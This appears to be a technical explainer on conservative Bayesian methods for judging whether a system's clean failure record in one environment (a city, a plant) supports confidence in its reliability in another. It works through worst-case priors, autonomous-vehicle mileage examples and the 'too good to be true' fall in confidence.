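An assessor who states only one belief about f cannot gain confidence from earlier successes. If that belief is a 5% doubt that f reaches 0.9, the worst-case prior puts all the probability at 0.9 or just below it. Success is almost equally likely in both cases, so the doubt stays at 5% no matter how many products succeed.

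The assessor can learn from earlier successes by adding a second belief, a 10% doubt that f reaches 0.99. Suppose imperfect products have a pfd of 10^-3. Ten earlier products that each passed 10,000 demands reduce the doubt that f reaches 0.9 from 5% to 2.1%. If each had passed a million demands, the doubt would still be 2.1%, but fifty products with 10,000 demands each reduce it to 0.05%. Longer records help when 10,000 demands are too few to expose an imperfect product. If the pfd of imperfect products is 10^-6, ten products reduce the doubt only to 4.96% with 10,000 demands each, but to 2.9% with a million each.

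Zhao and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume a single known pfd for all imperfect products, so they also let these pfds vary freely. A clean record could then also be explained by a process that makes very reliable but imperfect products. With one belief about f and one about this second explanation, ten clean products raise the worst-case doubt from 5% to as much as 5.7%. To get a useful result, the assessor has to state two beliefs about f and set a firm upper limit on the share of products that are imperfect but pass all their demands.

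That limit can determine the outcome. In an illustrative negotiation over fifty clean products, the company's doubt falls from 5% to 0.05% while the regulator's rises from 10% to 11%, mainly because the company puts the limit at 0.91% and the regulator at 9.8%. Even the company has shown only that the process probably makes at least 90% of its products perfect, so from this evidence it can claim a probability of about 90% that the next one will be perfect. Zhao and colleagues also doubt that many developers will have fifty comparable products.

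Indifference alone gives a weaker guarantee that needs no prior. Suppose the program will face X demands in each of j + 1 environments, and every order of the environments is equally probable. If it fails in exactly one environment, that one is equally likely to be any of the j + 1. The chance that the program succeeds in the first j environments and then fails in the last is therefore at most 1/(j + 1), or one in ten when j is nine. This bound applies to the whole sequence before any results are known. Once the program has succeeded in nine environments, its chance of failing in the tenth could be higher than one in ten if nine successes in a row were unlikely.

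Statisticians have developed this idea for conformal prediction, which sets error limits without a prior. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, derive a form of exchangeability for grouped data, where exchangeability means that order carries no information. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) also uses observations from the new group, and the number of these can be set separately from the sizes of the earlier groups. Its guarantee is still an average over groups, but a regulator has to decide about one particular plant.

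### When indifference fails

None of these methods works unless the new environment resembles the old ones. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) notes more generally that data from several environments should improve predictions only if those environments share characteristics with the target.

Zhao and colleagues find the assumption most convincing for products when one company has built a product line with the same team, methods and tools. It is harder to believe for all products built to a certain standard, because a little more investigation might show systematic differences between them. They apply the same reasoning to a component installed at many plants. There may then be many earlier environments, and the model can support fairly strong conclusions if the new plant belongs to the same population.

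Indifference depends partly on how much the assessor knows. An assessor who learns that strain builds up more slowly at plant B has a reason to expect the strain detector to fail more often there, and is no longer indifferent. Engineers who had compared the trajectories of Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 would not have been indifferent either. But someone who relied on the specification, which left out the trajectory, could honestly have seen no reason to expect a difference. Indifference therefore carries little weight unless the assessor has looked for differences.

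The earlier environments may also be too much alike. Nine plants of the same design, run by one operator under the same procedures, could present almost the same mix of demands. If they amount to a single environment, the probability of perfection in the next is 2/3 rather than 10/11. The model assumes nine separate draws, and nine clean records are not enough to tell whether that assumption holds.

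Zhao and colleagues warn that the earlier cases may not be a random sample, and that some failure reports may be untrustworthy. A supplier naturally lists the sites where its product worked. If the product also failed at three plants that the supplier left out, the uniform prior gives 10/14, or 71%, instead of 91%. An assessor therefore needs a list of every installation, including those where the operator has since removed the product.

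## Using confidence that the new environment is no worse

Few assessors have clean records from nine earlier environments. More often a program has run in only one, and the assessor knows something particular about the move. The transients at the new plant may be gentler, for example, or the roads in the new city may be much like those in the old one. Such knowledge supports a belief that the program will be at least as reliable in B as it was in A. The assessor's probability that this is true is the confidence in improvement,

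φ = P(X_B ≤ X_A).

Despite its name, this belief includes the case of no improvement, where the two pfds are equal. Zhao and colleagues worked out how much of A's record can be applied to B under this belief. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) looks at the kinds of evidence that could support it.

### Two unknown pfds

The prior for one environment is a distribution over the possible values of a single pfd, but for two environments it is a joint distribution over pairs of values (X_A, X_B). These pairs form a square with X_A on the horizontal axis and X_B on the vertical axis, each running from 0 to 1. The two pfds are equal on the diagonal, and X_B is less than X_A below it, so φ is the prior probability on or below the diagonal and 1 − φ is the probability above it.

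For a given pair, the chance of seeing n_A failure-free demands in A and n_B in B is

L = (1 − X_A)^(n_A) × (1 − X_B)^(n_B).

Posterior confidence in the required bound p is then the average of L over the pairs with X_B ≤ p, as a share of its average over all pairs:

P(X_B ≤ p | n_A, n_B) = E[L, counting only pairs with X_B ≤ p] / E[L].

The record from A affects this result only if the prior links the two pfds. If the assessor thought them independent, the factor for A would cancel, and even a billion failure-free miles in A would not change the result for B. The link is also the part of the prior that is hardest to justify. Suppose the assessor sorts each pfd into ten ranges. Describing the two pfds separately takes nine probabilities each, or 18 in all. Describing them jointly takes 99, and the other 81 concern only how the two pfds are related. Experience with the program itself is little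 help in choosing those 81, because the program has only one pair of pfds and nobody observes either of them exactly.

Littlewood and colleagues think that specifying a full joint prior is infeasible in most cases. They study a system and its replacement in a single environment, but note that the same mathematics applies to one system in two environments. The assessor typically knows a lot about the old situation and little about the new one, but has some reason to think the new one is better.

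Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the distribution for A as the prior for B is optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that B is no worse. In one of their examples, the distribution for A is a Beta distribution with a mean of 10^-3. After 100,000 failure-free demands in B, this prior gives an expected pfd of 8.9 × 10^-6. The worst case consistent with the same belief is 2.6 × 10^-5, about three times as high.

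The shortcut of using A's distribution for B fails where A is unreliable. There, the worst-case prior makes B more reliable than A, but only by enough to give it a good chance of passing the tests. Where A is very reliable, the prior makes B exactly as reliable. A failure-free run in B therefore reduces doubt about B more slowly than the shortcut implies.

### The three-point prior

Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for much less than a joint prior. The assessor states θ, the probability that the system met its engineering goal ε in A, and φ, the confidence in improvement. The only other input is a floor, p_l, below which neither pfd can lie (again 10^-15 per mile for vehicles). When the required bound p is above ε and φ is above 1 − θ, the lowest posterior confidence consistent with these beliefs is

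P(X_B ≤ p | n_A, n_B) = G / (G + H + J), where

G = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)^(n_A + n_B)

H = (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(n_A + n_B)

J = (1 − φ)(1 − p_l)^(n_A) × (1 − p)^(n_B).

Each term comes from one point of the worst-case prior.

| Term | X_A | X_B | Prior probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | ε | ε | φ + θ − 1 | The system just meets its goal in A and is no better in B |
| H | p | p | 1 − θ | The system missed its goal in A and just fails the required bound in both environments |
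| J | p_l | p | 1 − φ | The system is almost perfect in A but just fails the required bound in B |

(As in the single-environment formula, a pfd "at p" here means one just above it.)

The proof starts with any permitted prior and makes it less favourable to the claim in steps. The values ε and p and the diagonal divide the square into seven regions. Within each region, a single point can replace the whole distribution without changing the result. The proof then moves each point to the position in its region that most weakens the claim. Finally, it moves probability between regions as far as θ and φ allow, which leaves four regions empty. Salako and Muhammad note that worst-case priors in problems of this kind are always discrete, whether there is one unknown or several.

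The doubt about improvement, 1 − φ, has to lie above the diagonal, where the system is worse in B than in A. It weakens the reliability claim most where the system fails the bound in B but is as good as possible in A, because failure-free operation in A is then almost no evidence against such a system. The doubt about the engineering goal, 1 − θ, weakens the claim most on the diagonal, at the bound. A system there fails the bound in B but is no worse than it was in A, so its probability does not count towards 1 − φ. The remaining probability has to go to systems that satisfy both beliefs, and the worst-case prior puts it on those that are no better than the beliefs require.

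Because the two doubts apply to different pairs of pfds, they add up. The favourable probability is what remains after subtracting both:

1 − (1 − θ) − (1 − φ) = φ + θ − 1.

If φ ≤ 1 − θ, the guaranteed confidence is zero. The stated beliefs then permit a prior in which every system that met its goal in A is inadequate in B, while every system that is no worse in B was already inadequate in A. No amount of failure-free operation in either environment can raise the guaranteed confidence. For an assessor with θ = 0.9, this happens only when φ is 0.1 or less, which is very little confidence that B is no worse. But it also happens when an assessor gives each belief a probability of 0.5.

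### From City A to City B

Zhao and colleagues apply the theorem to a company that has tested a self-driving vehicle in City A and wants to use it in City B, where road conditions seem similar. The figures are those of the earlier vehicle example: p is the human rate of 1.09 × 10^-8 fatal accidents per mile, ε is a hundred times lower, and θ is 0.9. The vehicle has driven 69 million miles in City A without a fatality, just enough for 95% confidence that it meets the bound there. (In one place the paper describes this claim as "100 times safer than humans", but the calculation is for a vehicle as safe as a human driver.)

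If φ = 1, the J term disappears and the formula becomes the one for a single environment, with n_A + n_B in place of n. Every mile in City A then counts as a mile in City B, and no further driving is needed. This requires certainty only that City B is no worse than City A, not that the two are equally safe.

With φ = 0.99, the calculation goes as follows.

| | Meets goal in both cities (G) | Fails bound in both (H) | Almost perfect in A, fails bound in B (J) |
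|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Chance of 69 million clean miles in A | 0.9925 | 0.4714 | 1.0000 |
| Product | 0.8833 | 0.0471 | 0.0100 |

Before the vehicle has driven a mile in City B, the confidence that it meets the bound there is 0.8833/(0.8833 + 0.0471 + 0.0100), or 93.9%. In terms of odds, this is 0.8833 to 0.0571, or 15.46 to 1. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Each clean mile in City B multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/(1 − p), because both unfavourable points have the same pfd in B. The number of miles needed is therefore

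n_B = ln(19/15.46) / (p − ε) = 0.2062 / (1.079 × 10^-8) ≈ 19 million.

A doubt of one percentage point has such a large effect because City A's record had only just reached the target. The 69 million miles reduced the doubt about the engineering goal to about 5%, so any additional doubt would mean missing the target.

With φ = 0.8, the prior probabilities are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The same steps give 73.8% confidence before any driving in City B, and a requirement of 177 million miles there. Zhao and colleagues report around 170 million. The next table adds an intermediate case, and its last column shows the requirement under the same beliefs if nobody had driven in City A.

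| φ | Confidence in B before driving there | Miles needed in B | Miles needed in B without A's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | None | 69 million |
| 0.99 | 93.9% | 19 million | 79 million |
| 0.95 | 89.7% | 73 million | 112 million |
| 0.8 | 73.8% | 177 million | 194 million |

City A's 69 million miles reduce the driving needed in City B by 60 million miles when φ is 0.99, but by only 17 million when φ is 0.8. At φ = 0.8, more driving in City A can at most rule out the possibility that the vehicle fails the bound in both cities, which leaves confidence in City B at about (φ + θ − 1)/θ, or 78%, before any driving there. A very long record in City A can even reduce this confidence. For City A's record alone to give 95% confidence in City B, φ has to be above about 0.955, however many miles the vehicle has driven. At φ = 0.99, about 93 million miles in City A would be enough.

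### Whether the assessor can ignore City A

City B requires 177 million miles, two and a half times the 69 million required for City A. This seems paradoxical, because the assessor already has a clean record from City A and thinks City B is probably no worse. Even when φ = 0.95, City B requires more miles than City A.

Most of the difference comes from θ. The assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle meets its goal in City A, but has stated no such belief about City B. The assessor's beliefs guarantee only 70% confidence (φ + θ − 1) that it meets the goal in City B. An assessor with θ = 0.7 would have needed 194 million miles in City A, the same number as for City B without A's record. A's record helps only a little because by far the largest remaining doubt is that the vehicle is excellent in A and inadequate in B, and driving in A cannot reduce that doubt.

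Zhao and colleagues expect an assessor to ask why not discard City A's record and start from scratch. They reply that discarding knowledge may be unwise, although comparing the results with and without it can be informative. They add that City A's lower figure depended on a strong belief that is missing for City B. An assessor who discards both the record and φ has no stated belief about City B, so CBI gives no guarantee. The alternative is the classical test, which takes 275 million miles, compared with 177 million when the assessor keeps the record and φ. This advantage disappears when φ falls to about 0.57. Below that, the assessor would do better with the classical test, if they accept its different meaning of confidence.

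The assessor may be able to defend θ = 0.9 for City B directly, for instance if the confidence comes from a verified safety monitor that should work equally well in both cities. Salako and colleagues derive the worst case for this stronger set of beliefs. With the same 69 million miles in City A, their formulas reduce the requirement for City B from 19 to 11 million miles at φ = 0.99 and from 73 to 47 million at φ = 0.95. The requirement is 81 million for any φ between 0.1 and 0.9, so the assessor need not argue for an exact value in that range.

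But 81 million is still more than the 69 million that City B would need, under the same belief about it, if nobody had ever driven in City A. This is because the stated beliefs allow some of the 90% for City B to belong to vehicles that are very unreliable in City A. The clean record rules those vehicles out, which removes part of that 90%. It is odd to believe that a vehicle could be so unreliable in City A yet good in City B, and an assessor who rejects this should state a further belief that excludes it. Ignoring the record just to get the lower figure is harder to defend. Salako and colleagues call it unethical and dangerous to choose among formal beliefs by how favourable their results are.

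### Adding a safety monitor

All of this requires a value for φ. In 2020 Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified the belief that B is no worse, although engineers in several industries rely on it informally. Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence that could justify a value. Each supports an argument that B is no worse if some premise holds, and the doubt 1 − φ must include the chance that the premise is false.

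The most straightforward argument concerns a change to the system rather than to its surroundings. Engineers leave the old system as it is and add an independent monitor that can trigger the safety action by itself. Let U_A be the set of demands on which the old system fails unsafely, and U_B the set on which the new combination does. The combination fails only if both parts fail, so U_B lies inside U_A, and

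X_B = Σ P(D) over U_B ≤ Σ P(D) over U_A = X_A,

where P(D) is the probability of demand D. Nobody has to know which demands are in either set, or how probable they are.

The premise is that the monitor can only add correct actions. This could be false if the monitor delays the old system, shares a power supply with it, or takes an action that is dangerous in some circumstances. Littlewood and colleagues similarly warn that replacing a component with one that is more reliable by its own specification can still make the system worse, if that specification misdescribes what the system needs from the component. The inertial units on Ariane 5 are an example, because their specification required them to shut down after an error.

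The inequality also requires P(D) to be the same in both sums. If a utility adds a monitor and moves the system to another plant at the same time, the argument covers only the monitor. For the strain detector, a monitor that caught half the failures would reduce the pfd at plant B from 0.02 to 0.01, which is still 100 times the original pfd at plant A.

### Stress tests

Stress tests, which make A deliberately harder than B, can also support φ. In terms of the class shares and the pfds within each class,

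X_A − X_B = Σ (a_i − b_i) × q_i.

Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the differences a_i − b_i add up to zero. Subtracting the same constant c from every q_i therefore changes nothing:

X_A − X_B = Σ (a_i − b_i) × (q_i − c).

Suppose the testers have increased the share only of classes whose pfd is above c, and reduced the share only of classes whose pfd is below it. Then no term in the sum is negative, and X_B cannot exceed X_A. The testers don't need to know the pfd of each class, only whether it is above or below c.

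This works only if q_i is the same in the test as in real use. If it is q_i in A but r_i in B, the difference becomes

X_A − X_B = Σ (a_i − b_i) × q_i − Σ b_i × (r_i − q_i).

The first sum is the safety margin that the stress test creates. The second is the harm done by changes within the classes, which the design of the shares does not limit. In the earlier example, fast transients made up half of the tests but only 10% of demands in B, and X_A was 5.05 × 10^-4 while X_B was 1.09 × 10^-4.

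Suppose that the simulator produces smooth slow transients, while the real ones carry sensor noise that the software handles badly. If the pfd for real slow transients in B is 10^-3, the same as for fast ones, instead of 10^-5, X_B rises to 10^-3, twice X_A, even though the testers ranked the classes correctly and gave more weight to the harder one. In this example, the pfd for slow transients could rise 45-fold before X_B exceeded X_A. That is a wide margin, but the pfd for the broad class of alarm-level ramps rose 200-fold when the strain detector moved from plant A to plant B.

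Salako and colleagues therefore require the mix of demands within each class to be the same in the test as in B. They note that the argument could fail if a defect in the software that generates the tests changed the q_i, or if the testers were wrong about which classes are stressful.

The second risk is greater for software faults than for hardware limits. Engineers may know from physics that a sensor saturates in fast transients, and that this system will therefore fail more often on them. For design faults, they usually know only that earlier programs tended to fail more often on some classes of demand. Salako and colleagues point out that the argument then applies to expected pfds, so its conclusion is E[X_B] ≤ E[X_A].

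An invented example shows how much weaker this is. Suppose that slow transients have a pfd of 10^-4. There is a 10% chance that a fault in the program gives fast ones a pfd of 10^-2, and a 90% chance that fast ones never cause a failure. The expected pfd for fast transients is 10^-3, ten times that for slow ones, so the testers again use equal numbers of each. The expected pfd is 5.5 × 10^-4 in A and 1.9 × 10^-4 in B, but A is harder than B only if the fault is present, so φ is 0.1. If the fault is absent, X_A is 5 × 10^-5 and X_B is 9 × 10^-5, because only slow transients then cause failures and B has more of them. With θ = 0.9, the guaranteed confidence in B would be zero.

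### An off-the-shelf controller in gentler use

Salako and colleagues use the industrial controller both as an argument against strict proven-in-use rules and as one of their sources of φ. The case for the controller rests on its good record in A, the gentler inputs in B and the absence of complaints from other users.

The premise is that the inputs likely to make this controller fail are the same ones that tend to make others of its type fail. Its record can't confirm this, because it has hardly ever failed and so gives almost no information about which inputs would cause a failure. Its one serious fault might be triggered by an input that its competitors handle correctly and that is more common in B. The absence of complaints from other users is also weak evidence unless somebody collects complaints, and those users may never have run the functions that B needs.

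The controller also lacks an argument like the one for the monitor, which holds whatever the true value of X_A. (Salako and colleagues treat that as a stronger belief than φ alone.)

Littlewood and colleagues cite Ariane 5 as a well-known case in which the belief that the new environment was no worse proved wrong. It corresponds to the point in the three-point prior where a system is almost perfect in A and inadequate in B. The theorem places such a system just above the bound in B because that is where it is most likely to pass further tests. The Ariane software was far above the bound and failed on its first use in the new environment, so a single realistic test with the new trajectory would have exposed the problem.

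### Putting a number on the doubt

Salako and colleagues would normally base φ on prudent use of historical evidence about similar systems, such as how often added safety features have made matters worse. For bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest that 0.5 would be conservative, because programmers are more likely to improve a program than to damage it. That is probably true, but with φ = 0.5 the company would need 303 million clean miles in City B, more than under the classical test.

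Useful values of φ are much higher, and past moves may not provide enough evidence to justify them. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule for n successes in n cases, a φ of 0.99 would require 98 comparable moves, none of which had made the system less reliable, and a φ of 0.98 would require 48. Lowering φ from 0.99 to 0.98 raises the requirement for City B from 19 million miles to 35 million. Successes are also difficult to count, because if a product has never failed in either environment, nobody can tell in which one its pfd is lower.

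## When more success in the old environment lowers confidence in the new one

Failure-free miles in A usually raise the guaranteed confidence in B, because they are evidence of reliability in A and B is probably no worse. But Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, describe two "paradoxical" effects of the belief P(X_B ≤ X_A) = φ, which can occur even when the assessor has a defensible value for φ. The first success in A can lower the guaranteed confidence in B, and after a long failure-free record, further success can lower it again.

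### A drop, a rise and a fall

Both effects appear in an example from Salako and colleagues. The required bound for a vehicle is p = 10^-8 fatal accidents per mile and the engineering goal is ε = 10^-10. The assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle meets the goal in A, 90% confident that it meets the goal in B, and 95% confident that B is no worse than A (θ = 0.9, φ = 0.95). Because the assessor now also has a belief about B, the worst-case prior has four points instead of three.

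| Vehicle | X_A | X_B | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good in both | ε | ε | φ + θ − 1 = 0.85 |
| Inadequate in both | p | p | φ − θ = 0.05 |
| Excellent in A, inadequate in B | p_l | p | 1 − φ = 0.05 |
| Useless in A, good in B | 1 | ε | 1 − φ = 0.05 |

Before any driving, confidence in B is 0.85 + 0.05, or 90%. The 0.05 is the probability that the vehicle is adequate in B but useless in A, where it would have a fatal accident on every mile. One clean mile in A rules this out. The remaining 10% is split equally between vehicles inadequate in both environments and vehicles inadequate only in B, and one clean mile rules out almost none of it. Confidence in B falls to 0.85/0.95, or 89.5%.

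The drop is small because the assessor's beliefs are strong. With θ = 0.6 and φ = 0.8, the four probabilities are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and one clean mile lowers the confidence from 60% to 50%.

The rest of the curve is easiest to follow in odds. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds between any two points by the ratio of their chances of producing the record. For n_A clean miles in A, the odds of "good in both" against "inadequate in both" grow by

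[(1 − ε)/(1 − p)]^(n_A),

while the odds of "good in both" against "excellent in A, inadequate in B" shrink by

[(1 − ε)/(1 − p_l)]^(n_A).

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues write that any point loses probability relative to the points on its left, where X_A is lower. The table shows the two odds for their example, with no driving in B.

| Clean miles in A | Odds against "inadequate in both" | Odds against "excellent in A, inadequate in B" | Confidence in B |
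|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 17 | 90.0% |
| 1 | 17 | 17 | 89.5% |
| 12 million | 19 | 17 | 90.0% |
| 100 million | 46 | 16.8 | 92.5% |
| 460 million | 1,600 | 16.2 | 94.1% |
| 10 billion | over 10^44 | 6.3 | 86.2% |
| 50 billion | over 10^200 | 0.11 | 10.3% |

The first few hundred million failure-free miles in A mainly rule out vehicles that are inadequate in both environments. The remaining possibilities are a vehicle with a failure rate of 10^-10 in A and one with a rate of practically zero. Ten billion failure-free miles are more likely from the second vehicle, which does not meet its bound in B.

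The peak comes where the two effects balance, at about

n_A = ln[(φ − θ)(p − ε) / ((1 − φ)ε)] / p.

In this example, the peak is at ln(99)/10^-8, or 460 million miles, whatever the value of n_B. If the assessor has no separate belief about B, the first drop disappears because confidence starts at 85% instead of 90%. The peak moves to 529 million miles, but confidence still falls after that.

The peak scales with 1/p, so a larger p can bring it down from half a billion miles to a range that testing reaches in practice. For a reactor protection system with a required bound of 10^-3 and a goal of 10^-5, the same beliefs give a peak at about 4,600 demands, fewer than the number of tests run for Sizewell B.

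Zhao and colleagues had already noticed this fall in confidence in 2020 and called it the "too good to be true" stage. In their example of a move from City A to City B, with φ = 0.99, the company needs no driving in City B if it has between 93 million and 14 billion clean miles in City A. If it has 20 billion, it needs 59 million miles in City B, and every 99 further clean miles in City A add one mile to that requirement.

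An analysis that covers only short records will miss this effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a vehicle that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of its winter driving and 9% of its summer driving, and the paper takes this as support for φ = 0.9. It sets θ = 0.8 in both seasons, with a goal of 10^-4 and a bound of 10^-3 per scenario. After 200 clean summer scenarios, the reported confidence is 84.4% without any winter record and 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. The paper describes the benefit of the winter record as levelling off.

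For the same beliefs, the 2021 formula gives 82.7% and 84.7%. A permitted prior produces these lower figures, so the reported ones can't be guaranteed minimums. By the same formula, confidence peaks at 85.8% after about 2,200 winter scenarios, then falls to 75.5% by 10,000 instead of levelling off.

### Whether the worst case is absurd

Salako and colleagues explain that the fall reflects a belief that if the software turns out to perform extremely well in A, it must be inadequate in B, but only by enough to just miss its bound there. They expect readers to object, since experience would not normally support this belief. The belief behind the first drop is no more plausible, because it amounts to saying that a vehicle that crashes on every mile in A would be excellent in B.

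Salako and Muhammad stress that the assessor need not hold either belief. Still, an absurd worst case is a sign that something needs attention, and Salako and colleagues offer three explanations for it.

One explanation is that the assessor knows more than they have stated. Anyone who finds the crashing vehicle example ridiculous presumably believes that very bad performance in A makes good performance in B unlikely, and could state that belief formally. The added belief must be strong enough, though, since a rule that X_A cannot exceed 10^-6 would only spread the first drop in confidence over a few million miles. Salako and Zhao, who found a similar rise and fall in a single environment when tests may be correlated, also attribute it to thin prior evidence. They warn that having too little prior evidence can make testing futile, and advise assessors to gather enough before they start.

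The prior may instead be an extreme case of a plausible family. If so, Salako and colleagues say, it should not be ruled out just because its conclusions are unpleasant. Such a family could arise when engineers tune a controller closely to plant A, which may make it more reliable there and less reliable everywhere else. The three unprotected variables in the Ariane 4 software were a compromise of this kind. If part of the doubt about B concerns such systems, a better record in A than an ordinary system would produce is a reason to suspect one. Some fall in confidence is then reasonable, but the formula exaggerates it by assigning all of the doubt to these systems and treating them as almost perfect in A.

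The remaining explanation is a mistake, either in translating the evidence into formal beliefs or in the statistical model. The translation is especially suspect because "I am 95% confident that B is no worse" has more than one mathematical meaning.

### Four versions of "no worse"

The plain version, P(X_B ≤ X_A) = φ, gives one probability for all values of X_A taken together. It doesn't specify how the doubt is spread among those values, so the worst-case prior puts the doubt on the best values of X_A.

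Salako and colleagues study two stricter versions. One adds a condition on A itself:

P(X_B ≤ X_A and X_A ≤ α) = ψ,

where α is some pfd no lower than ε. The other requires the same φ within each of three ranges of X_A: up to ε, between ε and α, and above α. A fourth version, unconditional improvement, requires it for every possible value of X_A. The table applies all four to the same vehicle, with 95% as the stated confidence, α at the required bound and no driving in B. The figures are calculations from the formulas and definitions, not published results.

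| Version | No record in A | 75.5 million clean miles | 500 million | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.0% | 92.0% | 94.1% | 86.2% |
| Same φ in three ranges of X_A | 90.0% | 92.2% | 94.4% | 87.2% |
| B no worse and A within the bound | 95.0% | 94.7% | 94.2% | 86.2% |
| Same φ for every value of X_A | 90.0% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The third row starts at 95%, and so looks the most attractive, because the assessor has assumed the conclusion. If B is no worse than A and A is within the bound, then B is within the bound too. A clean record in A can then only lower confidence in B. Salako and colleagues derive a safe value of ψ from the plain belief by subtracting the doubt about whether A meets the bound. With 10% doubt about A, ψ is 0.85, and the confidence after 75.5 million miles is 89.1%, lower than with the plain belief.

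Splitting X_A into three ranges barely helps. It limits how much of the doubt can fall on vehicles that met their goal in A, but the worst-case prior still assigns that share to the most reliable of them in A.

Littlewood and colleagues mention another version, in which every pfd bound is at least as probable for B as for A. An assessor could believe this and also believe the two pfds are unrelated. The record from A would then have no effect on confidence in B.

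### Reusing the old distribution when B is certainly better

Littlewood and colleagues proved that reusing a complete distribution for X_A as the prior for B is optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A.

With no testing in B, the shortcut is exact, because the worst case is that B is only as good as A. With testing, the shortcut gives an expected pfd that is too low, and the error grows as testing continues. In the example with a mean pfd of 10^-3 for A, the expected pfd after 1,000 failure-free demands in B is 4.7 × 10^-4 by the shortcut and 5.0 × 10^-4 in the worst case. After 10,000 demands, it is 8.3 × 10^-5 by the shortcut and 1.4 × 10^-4 in the worst case.

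In the worst case, systems that are unreliable in A improve in B just enough to pass the tests. After n demands, their pfd in B is about 1/n higher than the worst-case expected pfd. For 10,000 demands, this gives them a pfd of 2.4 × 10^-4.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that, when φ = 1, miles in A count in full as miles in B. That finding assumed only a value for θ, and under that assumption the worst-case prior for A already puts every inadequate system just above the bound. Any improvement that made such a system harder to detect would also make it adequate.

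When the assessor is not certain of improvement, the conservative analysis again assigns the doubt to the cases where the pfd in A is lowest. For one of the distributions that Littlewood and colleagues use, a 1% doubt keeps the expected pfd in B above 1.0 × 10^-5 however many tests the system passes there, and a 10% doubt keeps it above 1.05 × 10^-4. They warn that someone who assumes a change of environment has no significant effect on their beliefs about the pfd may likewise be very optimistic.

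### Unconditional improvement

The cure for the fall is to stop the doubt from collecting where A is best. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues define unconditional improvement by requiring, for every interval I of possible pfds,

(1 − φ) × P(X_B ≤ X_A and X_A in I) = φ × P(X_B > X_A and X_A in I).

The probability that B is no worse than A is φ whatever the true pfd in A, so no amount of success in A changes the assessor's confidence that B is no worse.

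A simple bound follows when the system has not yet run in B. B meets the required bound if A meets it and B is no worse. These two events are independent, and the record from A affects only the first, so

P(X_B ≤ p | n_A) ≥ φ × P(X_A ≤ p | n_A).

A company with 95% confidence in City A and φ = 0.95 can claim at least 90.25% confidence in City B, which is the product of the two. As the clean record in City A grows, the company's confidence there approaches 100% and the lower bound for City B approaches φ.

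The 2022 theorem covers operation in B as well. As n_A grows without limit, the lowest posterior confidence in B tends to

φ(1 − ε)^(n_B) / [φ(1 − ε)^(n_B) + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^(n_B)].

The proof works on the square of possible pairs (X_A, X_B). Any permitted prior can be approximated as closely as one likes by a prior that puts all its probability on separate points along a finite number of vertical lines, each for one value of X_A. Moving these points up or down their lines then makes the prior less favourable, until every point lies on the diagonal, at X_B = ε, or at X_B = p.

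As n_A grows, each line loses probability to the lines on its left, so in the limit all the probability is on the leftmost line, at some value x. This x cannot exceed ε, because the assessor gives probability θ to pfds in A of ε or less. The argument so far also applies to the plain version, where the leftmost line might hold only systems that are inadequate in B. Under unconditional improvement, however, a fraction φ of the probability on every line must lie on or below the diagonal.

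On that last line, the worst arrangement for the fraction φ is to be on the diagonal, with X_B = x. The other 1 − φ lies above the diagonal, some of it possibly at ε and the rest at p. If M is the part at ε, the limiting confidence is

[φ(1 − x)^(n_B) + M(1 − φ)(1 − ε)^(n_B)] / [φ(1 − x)^(n_B) + M(1 − φ)(1 − ε)^(n_B) + (1 − M)(1 − φ)(1 − p)^(n_B)].

This decreases as x grows but increases as M grows, so its minimum is at x = ε and M = 0, which gives the theorem.

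### What unlimited success is worth

The limit is the formula for a single environment with φ in place of θ. After unlimited success in A, the assessor is in the same position as someone who knows nothing about A but has prior confidence φ that the system meets its engineering goal in B. The limit doesn't depend on θ, so an assessor who began with 10% confidence in A and one who began with 90% reach the same limit, though the first needs a longer record to get near it.

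With n_B = 0, the limit is exactly φ, so the record from A cannot raise guaranteed confidence in B above φ. The remaining doubt is about whether B is worse, and only operation in B provides evidence about that. If φ is lower than the assessor's direct confidence in B, the limit is below the confidence the assessor started with. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues study cases in which φ is higher than θ. They think this will be common, since an extra safety channel rarely reduces safety, whereas machine-learning systems often fail more often than desired.

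The next table gives the clean miles needed in City B for 95% confidence, using the figures from the City A example. The last column assumes the plain belief and a City A record of the most helpful length.

| φ | Unconditional improvement, unlimited record in A | Plain belief, best possible record in A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | None | 16 million |
| 0.9 | 69 million | 85 million |
| 0.8 | 144 million | 161 million |

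The saving is modest. The greater advantage is that a longer safe record in City A no longer ends up lowering confidence in City B. Under the plain belief, the requirement would grow without limit as the company kept driving safely in City A.

The top row requires no driving in City B. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that this is possible "in theory" whenever φ is at least as high as the confidence the regulator demands. The whole case for City B would then depend on an argument that nobody had tested there.

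They also report that both paradoxical effects disappear in their example. The fall does disappear, but their conditions still allow a small first drop. With θ = 0.9 for both environments and φ = 0.95, a permitted prior can still put 5% probability on vehicles that are almost useless in A, most of which are good in B. One clean mile in A removes these vehicles and lowers confidence in B from 90% to 89.8%, compared with 89.5% under the plain version. This drop does not occur if the assessor has no separate belief about B.

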